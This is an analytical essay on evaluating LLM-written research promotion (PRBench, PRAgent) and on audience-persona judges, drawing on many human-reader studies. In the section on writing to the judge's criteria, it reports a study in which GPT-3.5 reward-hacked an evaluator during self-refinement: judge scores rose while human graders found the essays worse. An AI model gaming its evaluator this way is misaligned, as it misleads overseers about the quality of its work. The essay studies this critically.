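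Part of the gap may come from the annotators and the judge being asked different questions. The annotators chose on overall quality, engagement and clarity, while the judge had to decide which post an engineer would click on or which was better science communication. The annotators could also call a tie when two posts seemed equally good, an option the judge didn't have. But ties can't explain the whole gap, because even if the annotators had picked PRAgent's post in all 30 tied pairs, its win rate would have been 113 out of 128, or 88.3%.

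The readers differed too. For their other annotation work, the researchers recruited graduate students with strong backgrounds in the relevant fields. If similar people did these comparisons, they were closer to the professional audience than to the broad one, and no members of the general public took part. The paper doesn't report how many people saw each pair or how often they agreed. So 76.6% isn't the true value of either audience score. To find out how much of the gap comes from the judge, someone would have to give the two original prompts to real engineers and enthusiasts.

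### Ten papers on RedNote

Chen and colleagues also tried PRAgent on real social media users. They opened two new RedNote accounts with similar names, avatars and biographies, and chose ten recent papers that had not yet attracted much attention. Every day for ten days, both accounts posted about the same paper at noon Beijing time. One account used PRAgent and the other used direct prompting, both running on GPT-5. Neither account followed anyone or replied to comments.

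| | Direct prompting | PRAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 1,178 | 5,059 |
| Likes | 42 | 226 |
| Saves | 78 | 308 |
| Shares | 39 | 190 |
| New followers | 4 | 27 |

PRAgent's posts had more likes, saves and shares combined for each of the ten papers, and their total watch time was seven times as high. Both measures reflect choices by people who didn't know they were in an experiment, which no simulated audience can provide.

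Most of the difference is in views, though. People who saw a post were about as likely to react to either version. Likes per view rose only from 3.6% to 4.5%, and saves per view fell from 6.6% to 6.1%. Watch time per view rose more, by 64%, but PRAgent's posts also tend to be longer, so they take longer to read.

PRAgent's posts got four times the views, perhaps partly because of the writing, but the images also differed. The direct-prompting account always used a screenshot of the paper's first page, while PRAgent used figures from inside the paper. That difference alone could matter a great deal on a platform where people choose posts by their cover image. Recommendation systems can also amplify a small early lead. Because each method had only one account, the ten posts from PRAgent's account were not independent tests, and any advantage of the account itself could be mistaken for an effect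 of PRAgent.

The trial also had no human-written posts, so we can't use it to confirm that PRAgent beats people. It didn't record who the readers were and counted an engineer's like the same as a curious student's, so it provides no evidence on whether the judge is right to separate the two audiences.

### Writing to the judge's criteria

PRAgent's instructions name the same two audiences as the judge's prompts. For Twitter, they require a thread that satisfies both "busy professionals and curious enthusiasts". Many of the other instructions also closely match the judge's criteria. This gives PRAgent an advantage over direct prompting that has little to do with its team of agents.

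| Judge's criterion | Instruction to PRAgent |
|---|---|
| Compelling claim about performance (professional) | Open with a quantifiable achievement |
| Technical credibility (professional) | Support every key point with metrics, results and technical terms |
| Building intuition (broad) | Use analogies to build intuition |
| Excitement and "wow" factor (broad) | Open with a "wow" hook that surprises enthusiasts |
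| Clarity without oversimplification (broad) | Avoid both dry academic language and overly simple fluff |
| Potential for virality (broad) | Make the thread "excitingly viral" |

The direct-prompting baseline is a single sentence that doesn't mention an audience, a tone or a structure, so we can't tell how much of PRAgent's gain comes from its agents and how much from being given the criteria in advance. With PRAgent, GPT-4o's professional score rises from 28.1% to 75.8%, and its broad score from 64.5% to 98.0%.

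Telling a writer who the readers are is good practice, and real readers may well prefer the resulting posts. But the instructions are a problem if they raise the judge's score more than they help readers. For instance, a post might open with a dramatic number because the judge scores such openings highly, even if real engineers are tired of them.

The paper's ablation study, which removes one of PRAgent's three stages at a time, can't settle this. The average engagement score fell from 80.8 to 80.1 without the final rewriting stage, and to 79.6 without the drafting stage. Chen and colleagues use the same prompt in both stages, so the audience instructions remained whichever one they removed, and the small drops don't show how much those instructions matter. The engagement score also averages the two win rates with four ratings of single posts, so it doesn't isolate the win rates. The researchers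 strengthened direct prompting by adding an example post, with mixed results, but they didn't try adding the audience instructions, which would have been more revealing.

An older experiment gives some reason to think that shared criteria aren't harmful on their own. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays over five rounds. A second copy of the model scored each draft and gave feedback, using the same rubric as the first. The judge's scores rose well above those of human graders with the same rubric, who thought the essays got worse in the last round. PRAgent seems to face exactly this danger.

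But another copy of the judge, with the same rubric and no access to the earlier drafts and feedback, gave scores close to the human ones. When the writer and the judge had different amounts of the history, the gap between the judge and the human graders was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues conclude that the shared history mattered most. PRBench's judge receives only finished posts, and when GPT-5 is the writer, the judge is a different model, so its situation is closer to that of the accurate judge. However, those results are for essays and for models that are now very old, and no one has repeated the test with PRAgent. The human study can't replace that test, because it includes only posts written with the audience instructions.

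### When almost every post wins

With PRAgent, 18 of the 23 models score at least 95% for the broad audience, and 13 do so for professionals. Five score exactly 100% for the broad audience. At that level the benchmark can't show which model is better.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to its ceiling. They found saturation in 29 of 60 popular benchmarks. Their index compares the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$ with the standard error of that gap:

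$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right)$$

The index is near 0 when the top scores are clearly different and 1 when they are identical, and values of 0.9 or more count as very high saturation. For PRBench's professional scores on the core set, the index is about 0.46 for direct prompting and 0.91 for PRAgent. For PRAgent's broad scores, where the top five are all 100%, it is 1. The 0.91 depends on a cautious assumption by Akhtar and colleagues, who use the square root of the number of test items in the standard error to keep very large benchmarks from dominating their analysis. This treats 128 papers as about 11. With all 128, PRAgent's professional index would be below 0.4, and its broad index would still be 1.

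They point out that saturation on a valid benchmark may mean that models have solved the task. Models haven't solved PRBench's task, since human annotators still preferred the human post for 15 of the 128 papers. Broad scores near the ceiling also hide large differences in content. PRAgent's broad score with GPT-4o is 98.0%, only two and a half papers behind the version with GPT-5, but its posts score 46.6 for key facts, compared with 73.3 for the GPT-5 version. The professional scores are still far apart, at 75.8% with GPT-4o and 99.2% with GPT-5, so the broad score has saturated first.

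Newer models have even less room to stand out. PRBench's results stop at GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. By July 2026, *ReasFlow* (2026) had compared its system for applied mathematics research with GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and more models have been released since. Chen and colleagues revised their preprint once, five days after posting it in October 2025, and their code page lists only one release, from that month.

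The reference posts can be replaced if the benchmark becomes saturated. The human posts are only the first set, and a set of machine posts that beats them by a large enough margin can become the next one. Harder opponents would make differences between systems visible again. But the paper doesn't set the margin or require human readers to confirm the result. If the AI judge decides which posts qualify, PRAgent's posts would become the new standard for all 128 papers, including the 15 for which people preferred the human post.

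## Do real experts and general readers prefer different texts?

Separate scores for experts and general readers are useful only if the two groups prefer different texts. Studies with human readers show that they sometimes do, and can even pick opposite winners when comparing the same kinds of text.

### Opposite winners

The clearest evidence comes from literary prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading US master's programmes in creative writing to produce excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions and sample passages. In a second condition, they gave GPT-4o extra training (fine-tuning) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

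The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. They picked which excerpt was better written in some comparisons and which was closer to the author's style in others. The table gives the AI's approximate win rate.

| AI text and question | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
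| Prompted, style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned, writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned, style | 74% | 80% |

The figures for prompted AI are converted from odds ratios published by Chakrabarty and colleagues, who divide the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. With only two options, these odds are inverses of each other, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds of choosing the AI excerpt. Their ratio of 0.13 for trained writers therefore means a win rate of about 27%, not the 12% it would mean if read as ordinary odds. The same conversion reproduces the probabilities they publish for the fine-tuned model.

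Trained writers preferred the human excerpts by nearly three to one, while general readers slightly preferred the AI ones. GPT-4o's PRBench scores with the two simulated audiences show a similar gap. But fiction and promotional posts are so different that the resemblance may be a coincidence.

One weakness is that the expert judges also wrote the human excerpts. They never judged their own work, but they judged writers with much the same training, so their preference may partly reflect a taste in prose that other literary experts don't share.

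*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports results from the same 28 writers and 131 general readers, so it isn't independent confirmation. The winner of each pair is the text preferred by a majority of three experts or five general readers. When the AI was only prompted, experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of pairs, compared with 44.0% for general readers. That gives the AI a 17.3% win rate with experts, well below the 27% from individual choices, because a majority vote exaggerates whichever way a group leans. Anyone comparing a simulated win rate with a human one should check whether the human one counts individual choices or majority votes.

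A smaller study found a similar reversal in finance. Takayanagi, Takamura and colleagues (2025), in *Can GPT-4 Sway Experts' Investment Decisions?*, recruited five professionals with more than five years in the industry and eight students who had studied finance. Each participant read a neutral summary of a company's earnings call and predicted whether its shares would rise or fall over three days. They then read an opinionated analysis by GPT-4 or a professional analyst, and predicted again.

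On a five-point scale for convincingness, the students rated GPT-4's standard analyses 4.13 and the analysts' reports 3.22, while the professionals rated them 2.80 and 3.48. The students also changed their predictions more often after reading GPT-4's analyses (31.3% of the time) than after reading the analysts' reports (25.0%). The professionals changed theirs more often after reading the analysts' reports (28.3% against 24.7%). With only 13 participants, these differences in how often people changed their predictions could easily be due to chance. The ratings differ more clearly. Because the students knew some finance, people with no training might differ even more from professionals.

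### Errors that general readers miss

Experts may choose differently because they notice mistakes that general readers miss. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers and professional translators rate translations of news articles from 0 to 6. Both groups could see the original text. Two of the ten Chinese-to-English translations were by people. The professionals gave those two the highest scores, 4.34 and 4.29, and gave the best machine translation 4.03. The crowd workers ranked a machine translation first and one of the human translations seventh.

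That crowd ranking is partly noise. All ten of its scores fell between 4.83 and 5.11, and each sentence had one crowd rating but three professional ones. The English-to-German results are more informative because they include a human translation that linguists had reworded as much as possible. Professionals rated it 4.32, ahead of the best machine at 3.95, but crowd workers ranked it below two machines. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers favour literal translations, which are easier to rate.

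A separate panel of professionals marked individual errors and deducted more points for serious ones. Mistranslations, omissions and other accuracy errors made up about 62% of the machines' penalty points in German and 70% in English. A fluent mistranslation can look fine until someone checks it carefully against the original, and PRBench's judge can't make that kind of check because it never sees the paper.

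Missing the context can have the same effect. The 2025 paper *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* compared experts and crowd workers as judges of supportive replies. In 48% of the conversations where experts typically considered the reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought it validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way.

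### Easy and difficult prose

Fiction often has no error to find, and the two groups seem to value different things in it. Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked their judges to explain each choice. General readers often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. The trained writers said more about the narrator's perspective, the imagery and how the sentences worked.

One general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long. Wallace is famous for long sentences, so a reader who knows his work might see them as a strength of the imitation. But trained readers can also be drawn to easy prose. After learning that they had preferred some AI excerpts, one of the writers worried that they had been looking "primarily for just readability" and had passed over something more original.

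Ease may also explain a well-known result in poetry. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed non-experts poems by famous poets and imitations by ChatGPT. In one experiment, readers did slightly worse than chance at telling which poems humans had written. In the other, readers rated the AI poems higher (Davis 2024, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*). PsyPost's *People cannot tell AI generated from human written poetry* quotes the researchers' explanation that the AI poems were simpler, and that readers mistook the complexity of the human ones for machine incoherence.

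This study had no expert group, although people sometimes take it as evidence of a gap between experts and the public. Davis, a computer scientist, clearly dislikes ChatGPT's poems, but we can't infer from one critic what a panel of poets or scholars would think.

General readers don't always prefer machine-generated text, either. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 keen readers, who read 12 to 120 books a year, to compare published English translations of recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with translations by a system built on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. After reading both versions of an opening of about 8,000 words, the readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 cases (63%). Comparing the same texts in passages of about 300 words, they chose the human version 522 times out of 772 (68%).

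The two results, 63% and 68%, are similar, so they give little evidence that close reading changes people's minds. Only the second was statistically significant, probably because 772 judgements give a more precise estimate than 30. The readers praised the human translations for being clear, easy to read and immersive, so a taste for easy prose doesn't necessarily favour AI.

Jargon is another likely source of disagreement, since it saves specialists time but makes a text harder for other readers to understand. None of these comparisons varied only the jargon, so they can't show how much it matters.

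The two groups often agree when one text is clearly better. In the English-to-German test, crowd workers and professionals ranked the same two human translations highest and the same machine translation lowest. Trained writers and general readers also both preferred the fine-tuned AI's excerpts to the human ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the writers' change in preference partly to fine-tuning, which removed clichés that had counted against the prompted AI. A realistic AI judge should therefore give the two audiences different verdicts on some pairs and the same verdict on others.

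### Liking a text and understanding it

Readers may like one text best but understand another better. *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 150 US crowd workers who had no medical training. The study used 50 biomedical abstracts, each with a plain-language summary written by a person, and six more versions of each summary written by GPT-4. Some of the GPT-4 versions aimed for a particular quality, such as simplicity or faithfulness to the abstract.

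Readers rated the human and AI summaries about equally on nearly every quality, but they answered significantly more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human ones. When they had to write down what they remembered, there was no significant difference between the versions. Standard readability formulas, which mostly favor short words and sentences, scored the AI versions as easier. Neither these scores nor the readers' own ratings predicted the better multiple-choice results for the human summaries.

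Across individual responses, higher ratings went with slightly better answers. A rating one standard deviation higher predicted a score 0.04 to 0.05 higher, where 1 means that every answer was correct.

Readers can also misunderstand a text they find clear. In *Accuracy, readability, and understandability of large language models for prostate cancer information*, 514 crowd workers assessed simplified AI answers to nine medical scenarios. At least 89.5% called each answer clear, but for one answer, only 63.0% understood it correctly. PRBench's simulated public may likewise choose posts that only seem clearer.

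Readers can also prefer the text they understand better. In *Translating Legalese*, the study of US Supreme Court decisions, readers of GPT-4's summaries identified the court's ruling correctly about 80% of the time, an 11% increase over readers of the professional summaries. They were also more likely to say that the summaries had the right amount of detail and clarity, and that they would share them with friends or family.

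*RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) found the same agreement between ratings and comprehension on average, but not for individuals. Fifty people without medical training read expert-written summaries of three medical reviews. For three other reviews, they first questioned a chatbot and then read a summary tailored to their questions. Their average comprehension score rose from 9.03 to 9.83, and their ratings rose by about 0.3 on a five-point scale. But people who gave higher ratings didn't understand the summaries better, as the correlations were all between -0.08 and 0.08. With only 50 people, the study could have missed a modest correlation. The gains may also have come partly from the chatbot conversation or from practice, since participants always read the tailored summaries second.

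These studies don't show whether human or AI summaries are generally easier to understand. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4 and Chan and colleagues used the much newer GPT-5.2, but the study designs differed in too many other ways to attribute the different results to the change of model.

A text might benefit professionals by helping them make better decisions, but persuasive writing can make their decisions worse. In the finance study, the students' predictions were right 61.2% of the time after the neutral summary and 45.8% after the opinionated analysis. The professionals' accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 61.3% to 44.7%. The drop may be smaller elsewhere, because share prices are hard to predict over three days and the researchers had picked cases in which the analysis changed a forecasting model's prediction.

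### How often experts agree

If experts disagree with one another, no judge can match all of them. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement was higher for law and regulation than for the arts.

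The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound for a model trained on these choices, but the real limit could be higher. If 83% of experts favoured the same report in every pair, two experts picked at random would agree about 72% of the time ($0.83^2 + 0.17^2$), but a judge that always chose the favourite would agree with a random expert 83% of the time. If experts were instead unanimous on 43% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, two experts would still agree about 71% of the time, and no judge could do better than that. The limit is therefore somewhere between 71% and 83%, and three votes per pair aren't enough to show where.

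Experts can agree much less than this. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, human experts ranked summaries of 100 cancer research papers by relevance. Their agreement was 0.11 on a form of kappa, where 0 is chance agreement. The finance professionals' agreement, on a similar scale, was 0.77 about grammar but only 0.32 about which analyses were convincing and 0.17 about which were useful. PRBench's professional prompt concerns qualities closer to usefulness than to grammar.

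A professional win rate averaged over hundreds of papers could be sound even if experts would dispute many of the individual verdicts. In a translation study by Freitag and colleagues, two separate panels of six professionals evaluated the systems, one by giving overall ratings and the other by marking errors. The panels ranked the systems in mostly the same order, but their scores for individual sentences had a correlation of only about 0.5.

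An average preference also depends on who is on the panel. In *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?*, 21 raters compared human and AI titles for 50 medical papers and chose the AI title 61.8% of the time. Five of the 21 preferred the human titles overall, so a smaller panel could have favored them on average.

"Professional" can cover people with very different knowledge. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) asked experts to reconsider cases where they had disagreed with a model about research reports. Experts working slightly outside their specialty adopted the model's answer more often than specialists did, while specialists more often attributed the disagreement to subjective judgement. A biologist and a machine-learning engineer are both professionals, but they may want different things from a post about image generation.

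Researchers also can't rely on people to identify themselves as experts. In Guo and colleagues' study, 51% of responses from self-described experts had no correct answers to the three comprehension questions, compared with 13% of responses from people who had never encountered the topic. The study excluded anyone with medical training, so many of these "experts" were probably overconfident or not paying attention.

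General readers can disagree with each other even more than experts do. When Chakrabarty and colleagues asked which excerpt was better written, agreement on prompted AI text was 0.41 among trained writers and 0.08 among general readers. That means two writers chose the same excerpt roughly 77% of the time, and two general readers about 55%.

A simulated audience that gives one verdict per pair hides such divisions. Suppose that in every pair, 57% of general readers would choose the AI text. A judge that correctly identified the more popular text each time would give the AI a win rate of 100%. This could partly explain why PRAgent scored 100% with PRBench's simulated public. To match the 57%, a judge would have to predict the share of readers who prefer each text.

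## How can a judge be given an audience, and how much does it change the result?

An evaluator can give a judge an audience with one sentence or hundreds of detailed profiles. The table lists six methods in rough order of effort, with an example prompt for the REPA posts.

| Method | Example prompt |
|---|---|
| One-line role | "You are a machine-learning engineer. Which post is better?" |
| Role with criteria | "You are a machine-learning engineer. Choose the post that states the result faster and sounds more rigorous." |
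| Reader profile | "Reader: engineer, eight years' experience, reads between meetings. Importance out of 5: brevity 5, rigour 4, friendliness 1. Which post suits this reader?" |
| Separate criteria for each reader | "List what an engineer needs from a post when deciding whether to try a new method." Then: "Score both posts against this list." |
| Past judgements | "Here are eight pairs that one engineer compared, with the choices and reasons. Which of these two new posts would the same engineer choose?" |
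| Panel | The profile prompt, repeated for 50 different readers, with their votes combined |

Only the past judgements have to come from real readers. An evaluator can make up everything in the other five prompts, so a longer prompt isn't necessarily more realistic.

### Judging as a reader or for one

A judge prompted with "You are a beginner" chooses as the reader, based on preference, while a judge asked "Which post is better for a beginner?" chooses on the reader's behalf, based on benefit. If one post relies on a vivid but misleading analogy, a beginner might love it because they don't know enough to spot the mistake. A judge acting as a beginner should then pick that post, while a judge choosing for a beginner might reject it, and both verdicts would be reasonable.

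PRBench uses both forms. Its professional prompt has the judge choose as an engineer, while its broad prompt has it choose as a communicator for the public. An evaluator who only wants to predict readers' choices could avoid the ambiguity by asking, "Which post would most beginners choose?"

### Who the reader is and what the reader wants

Many audience prompts describe a person and also list what that person values. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, uses prompts for a "highly critical academic reviewer" and a "supportive teacher". The reviewer prompt also tells the judge to penalise vagueness and to lower the score when in doubt, while the teacher prompt tells it to give partial credit. Any difference in scores between the two prompts could therefore come entirely from these instructions rather than from the job titles.

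To separate the effect of the judge's persona from the effect of its criteria, an evaluator has to also test each persona with the other's criteria. Suppose a system's posts win 30% of comparisons when the judge is an engineer with an engineer's criteria, and 65% when it is an enthusiast with an enthusiast's criteria. The table shows two invented sets of results that both fit those scores.

| Stated reader | Stated criteria | If the criteria matter | If the identity matters |
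|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Engineer's | 30% | 30% |
| Engineer | Enthusiast's | 63% | 32% |
| Enthusiast | Engineer's | 32% | 63% |
| Enthusiast | Enthusiast's | 65% | 65% |

An evaluator who runs only the first and last rows can't tell whether the criteria or the identity made the difference. The score reflects the evaluator's beliefs about what engineers want if it was the criteria, and the model's assumptions about what they want if it was the identity. Either could be wrong, but real engineers could correct a list of criteria much more easily than a model's assumptions.

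The length of the prompt can also affect the verdict. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested how well 60 judge designs could tell whether answers were correct. Their leniency rate fell from 81.3% with a basic prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one. In a pairwise comparison, extra strictness should mostly cancel out because it applies to both texts, but it could still hurt the text with more small faults. If a one-line role and a full-page profile produce different results, prompt length may therefore explain part of the difference.

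Adding a criterion also doesn't guarantee that the judge will apply it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 medical conversations, kept each chatbot answer the same and reversed the meaning of the grading criterion. If the judge had followed the criterion, it should have reversed its verdict every time. The judge did so for only 16.8% of the answers from Gemma and 32.2% of those from LLaMA. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so imperfect reversals may explain some of the failures.

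### Letting a model write the criteria

*PersonaMatrix* (Berijanian, Orth and colleagues, 2025) evaluated legal summaries for six readers: a litigator, a legal educator, a journalist, an academic researcher, a policy advocate and a member of the public researching their own lawsuit. A model wrote the criteria for each reader, given only the reader's role and one sentence about how that reader would use a legal summary. A second step scored summaries against those criteria.

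The researchers started with 25 expert summaries of US civil rights cases. A language model rewrote each one in four steps along three separate scales, making it progressively shorter, plainer or more like a story. For each reader, the researchers recorded which version scored highest.

The simulated journalist and members of the public tended to prefer the third step towards plain language, which used simple analogies. The legal readers preferred more technical versions. None of the six readers favoured the plainest version, which used only basic vocabulary.

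The statistical evidence for these differences is modest. Comparing six readers with two generic judges on three scales allows 36 tests, and Berijanian and colleagues name four results below the usual 5% significance threshold. Chance alone would produce about two. Only one of the four, the journalist's preference on the story scale, would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction.

This method lets people read the criteria before scoring starts, so a litigator could point out mistakes in the list for litigators. But the study didn't compare the simulated readers' scores with real readers' scores. Its main index rises when the personas differ consistently from one another and from the generic judges, so six personas could score very well without resembling real people.

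### Learning from real choices

An evaluator can show the judge a reader's past choices instead of describing the reader. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness and could choose either reply or stay neutral. For each annotator and task, the judge's prompt included one to eight examples drawn from 40 of the annotator's judgements, and the judge was tested on another 60. Some prompts also included the annotator's spoken reasons, and others included a log of clicks and reading behaviour.

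Averaged over all set-ups, the examples raised accuracy from 45.2% to 48.0% on harmlessness and from 49.6% to 51.0% on helpfulness. Random guessing would score 33.3%. The largest improvement was 9.9 points, from eight examples with spoken reasons. The click logs often made the judge worse.

Some of this gain came from using the particular person's own examples. When the researchers used another annotator's examples instead, accuracy was 2.8 points lower on harmlessness and 4.4 points lower on helpfulness. But the judge was not significantly more accurate than always guessing each person's most common answer. On pairs where the annotator disagreed with the majority, the judge was right about 36 to 37% of the time. Random guessing would have been right on about a third of these pairs, and a judge that followed the majority would have been wrong on all of them.

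*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of judge using about 3,100 expert scores for 307 product ideas. The first received only the scoring rubric. The second also received examples scored by other experts, and the third received examples scored by the expert it was meant to imitate. On many criteria, the rubric-only judge agreed with experts little better than chance. Examples from other experts usually improved agreement, and examples from the imitated expert usually improved it more.

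For instance, one idea was to customise the interface of electronic medical records for different staff. An expert gave it 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. The judge given that expert's examples also gave it 2, while the judge given mixed examples gave it 4. The two judges' explanations described the idea in similar terms but applied different standards for innovativeness.

That difference matters less for win rates, because a strict expert and a generous one can disagree widely on the scores of two posts and still prefer the same one. Hirota and colleagues also checked whether each judge picked the same above-median ideas as the expert, which removes most of the effect of strictness. The personalised judge still did better on five of the six criteria. On technical validity, for example, the overlap rose from 0.59 to 0.71, where 1 means identical selections. Past judgements therefore seem to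 carry some information about taste as well as strictness.

These results suggest simulating a group of engineers by building a separate judge from each real engineer's past choices, then averaging the verdicts. Putting everyone's choices in one prompt might instead produce a judge with averaged standards that no real engineer holds.

### Panels of simulated readers

A panel can also consist entirely of invented people. In *Synthetic Reader Panels*, Zimmerman (2026) describes how a small publisher uses such panels to choose between book ideas. Each persona has an age, income, reading level, favourite and disliked genres, and many other traits. About 40% of a panel matches the book's target audience, 30% comes from similar groups, 20% is random, and 10% consists of simulated publishing experts. Every persona scores both ideas, and the idea with the higher weighted average advances.

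The profiles are detailed but not necessarily accurate. In one test of a children's novel, purchase intent was 100% among 120 simulated parents and school buyers, which would be very unlikely among 120 real ones. Zimmerman acknowledges that simulated readers tend to be too positive, and lists calibration against actual sales as future work.

In *Beyond a Single Judge*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected five human ratings for each of 7,000 screenshots of computer-generated interfaces. They then measured how closely several kinds of judge, including a panel, matched the average human rating. All the judges used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6.

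| Judge | Correlation with average human rating |
|---|---|
| One judge, no persona | 0.716 |
| Average of five differently worded prompts, no personas | 0.789 |
| Five personas described by their traits | 0.811 |
| Five personas with earlier answers about their preferences | 0.891 |
| The same five personas after discussion and weighted voting | 0.922 |

Describing five personas by their traits was only slightly better than rewording a neutral prompt five times, so much of the apparent benefit of a simple panel may come from averaging several verdicts. Giving each persona a record of its answers to earlier questions helped much more. But those answers were also simulated, so they made the ratings more specific without adding information about real users.

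### Four programmers and the same answers

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a reader profile can change a win rate. The researchers first studied how people informally test chatbots by surveying 51 mostly technical users and examining 40 public comparisons from places such as Reddit and YouTube. Of the users surveyed, 86% had come across a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

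The researchers then wrote four personas: a beginner student, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. Each profile combined a short description with weights from 1 to 5 for seven qualities, such as clarity, fit with the person's workflow and how human the answer felt. The researchers wrote these profiles before the experiments and didn't adjust them afterwards.

For the main test, pairs of models answered 100 short Python problems from the MBPP+ benchmark. Up to three LLM judges (GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B) compared the answers on all seven qualities from each persona's perspective. They saw each pair in both orders, and their stated confidence settled any conflicts. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, it won automatically. Otherwise, the weighted qualities determined the winner.

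The table shows how often the first model in each pair won on the original benchmark prompts. Ties, which made up at most 5% of any result, don't count as wins.

| Models | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 vs. GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.1 vs. GPT-4o | 9% | 16% | 63% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro vs. Gemma 3 4B | 48% | 53% | 48% | 66% |
| Qwen3-32B vs. Qwen3-14B | 54% | 62% | 53% | 38% |

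Every persona judged the same answers. In the first row, changing only the persona took GPT-5.1 from losing almost every comparison to winning a large majority, an 88-point difference in win rate.

Whether the code worked explains little of this result, since both models solved about 94% of the problems. The result doesn't depend on the weights either. When Itzhak and colleagues gave all seven qualities equal weight, the beginner and advanced scores were 4% and 91%. On a second benchmark, HumanEval+, they were 3% and 85%. Two of the three judges were also contestants, but the scores were similar, at 7% and 88%, with Qwen3-14B as the only judge.

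The likely explanation is the style of the answers. GPT-5.1 often gave short answers focused on the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long ones like a tutor's. The beginner profile specifies code that is "very clear and well-explained", which strongly favors GPT-OSS-20B, and the advanced profile specifies a preference for "minimal guidance and concise outputs", which strongly favors GPT-5.1.

The profiles therefore mix identity with criteria. The researchers neither removed the stated preferences nor gave the beginner's preferences to the advanced developer, so their results don't show whether the word "beginner" matters on its own.

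In another test, each problem was rewritten in the persona's voice, with details such as a request for a simple explanation, to tell the models who was asking. GPT-5.1's win rate against GPT-OSS-20B then rose to 77% for the beginner and fell to 58% for the advanced developer. Neutral rewording barely changed the original scores, so the added information about the user probably caused these shifts. GPT-5.1 can apparently write for beginners when the prompt indicates that the user is one, so its 3% score may reflect its default style more than its ability.

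### Real beginners or a stereotype?

The judges mostly agreed. On GPT-5.1 against GPT-OSS-20B, two judges gave the same verdict 82% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.38. Over all the comparisons, the figures were 78% and 0.39. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be low despite high agreement when one model nearly always wins. Two judges that each picked the same favourite 90% of the time at random would agree on 82% of pairs. But even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the judges understood beginners, because they could all share the same stereotype.

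Itzhak and colleagues also ran a small check with six graduate students, who each spent about an hour on 12 comparisons drawn from a set of 32 pairs. On the original prompts, the students agreed with the LLM judges 89% of the time and with each other 94% of the time.

Those figures are encouraging, but they don't validate the 3% and 91%. The students compared answers from GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, or from Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 3 4B, but saw none from GPT-OSS-20B. The study also left out pairs with very long answers and pairs on which the LLM judges disagreed too much, so the remaining ones were probably easier to judge. Most importantly, the students were told to choose for the persona, not for themselves, so their agreement shows that people and models understood the description similarly, but not what actual beginners would choose.

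On the rewritten prompts, the students agreed with each other only 40% of the time and with the LLM judges 50% of the time. Only eight pairs came from these prompts, and the students found the long answers exhausting to compare. The researchers call these results inconclusive and say they can't rule out a systematic bias in the judges.

Another test used profiles based on two real people. A language model extracted the preferences of a beginner from posts on a Reddit forum for learning Python, and those of an advanced programmer from the YouTube channel *Fireship*. The judges compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B on 25 of the original problems. GPT-5.1 won 4% of the time for the Reddit beginner, almost the same as for the invented one. It won 28% of the time for the YouTube programmer, compared with 91% for the invented advanced developer.

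With 25 problems, the 28% could easily be off by 15 points or more, but that can't explain a 63-point gap. The YouTube programmer makes tutorials and likes simple explanations, so the profile combines expert knowledge with some of a beginner's preferences. Being "advanced" therefore doesn't determine which answer a person will like, and the 91% reflects the one kind of expert described in the invented profile.

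Many real beginners probably want more explanation than experts do, so the direction of the result is plausible. Its size is much less certain, because a judge that always picks the majority's favourite exaggerates beginners' overall preference.

### When an average describes nobody

Combining personas into one score can hide large differences between them. GPT-5.1 lost heavily to GPT-4o with the beginner and intermediate personas and won clearly with the other two, but its four win rates average 44%, which looks like a fairly close contest.

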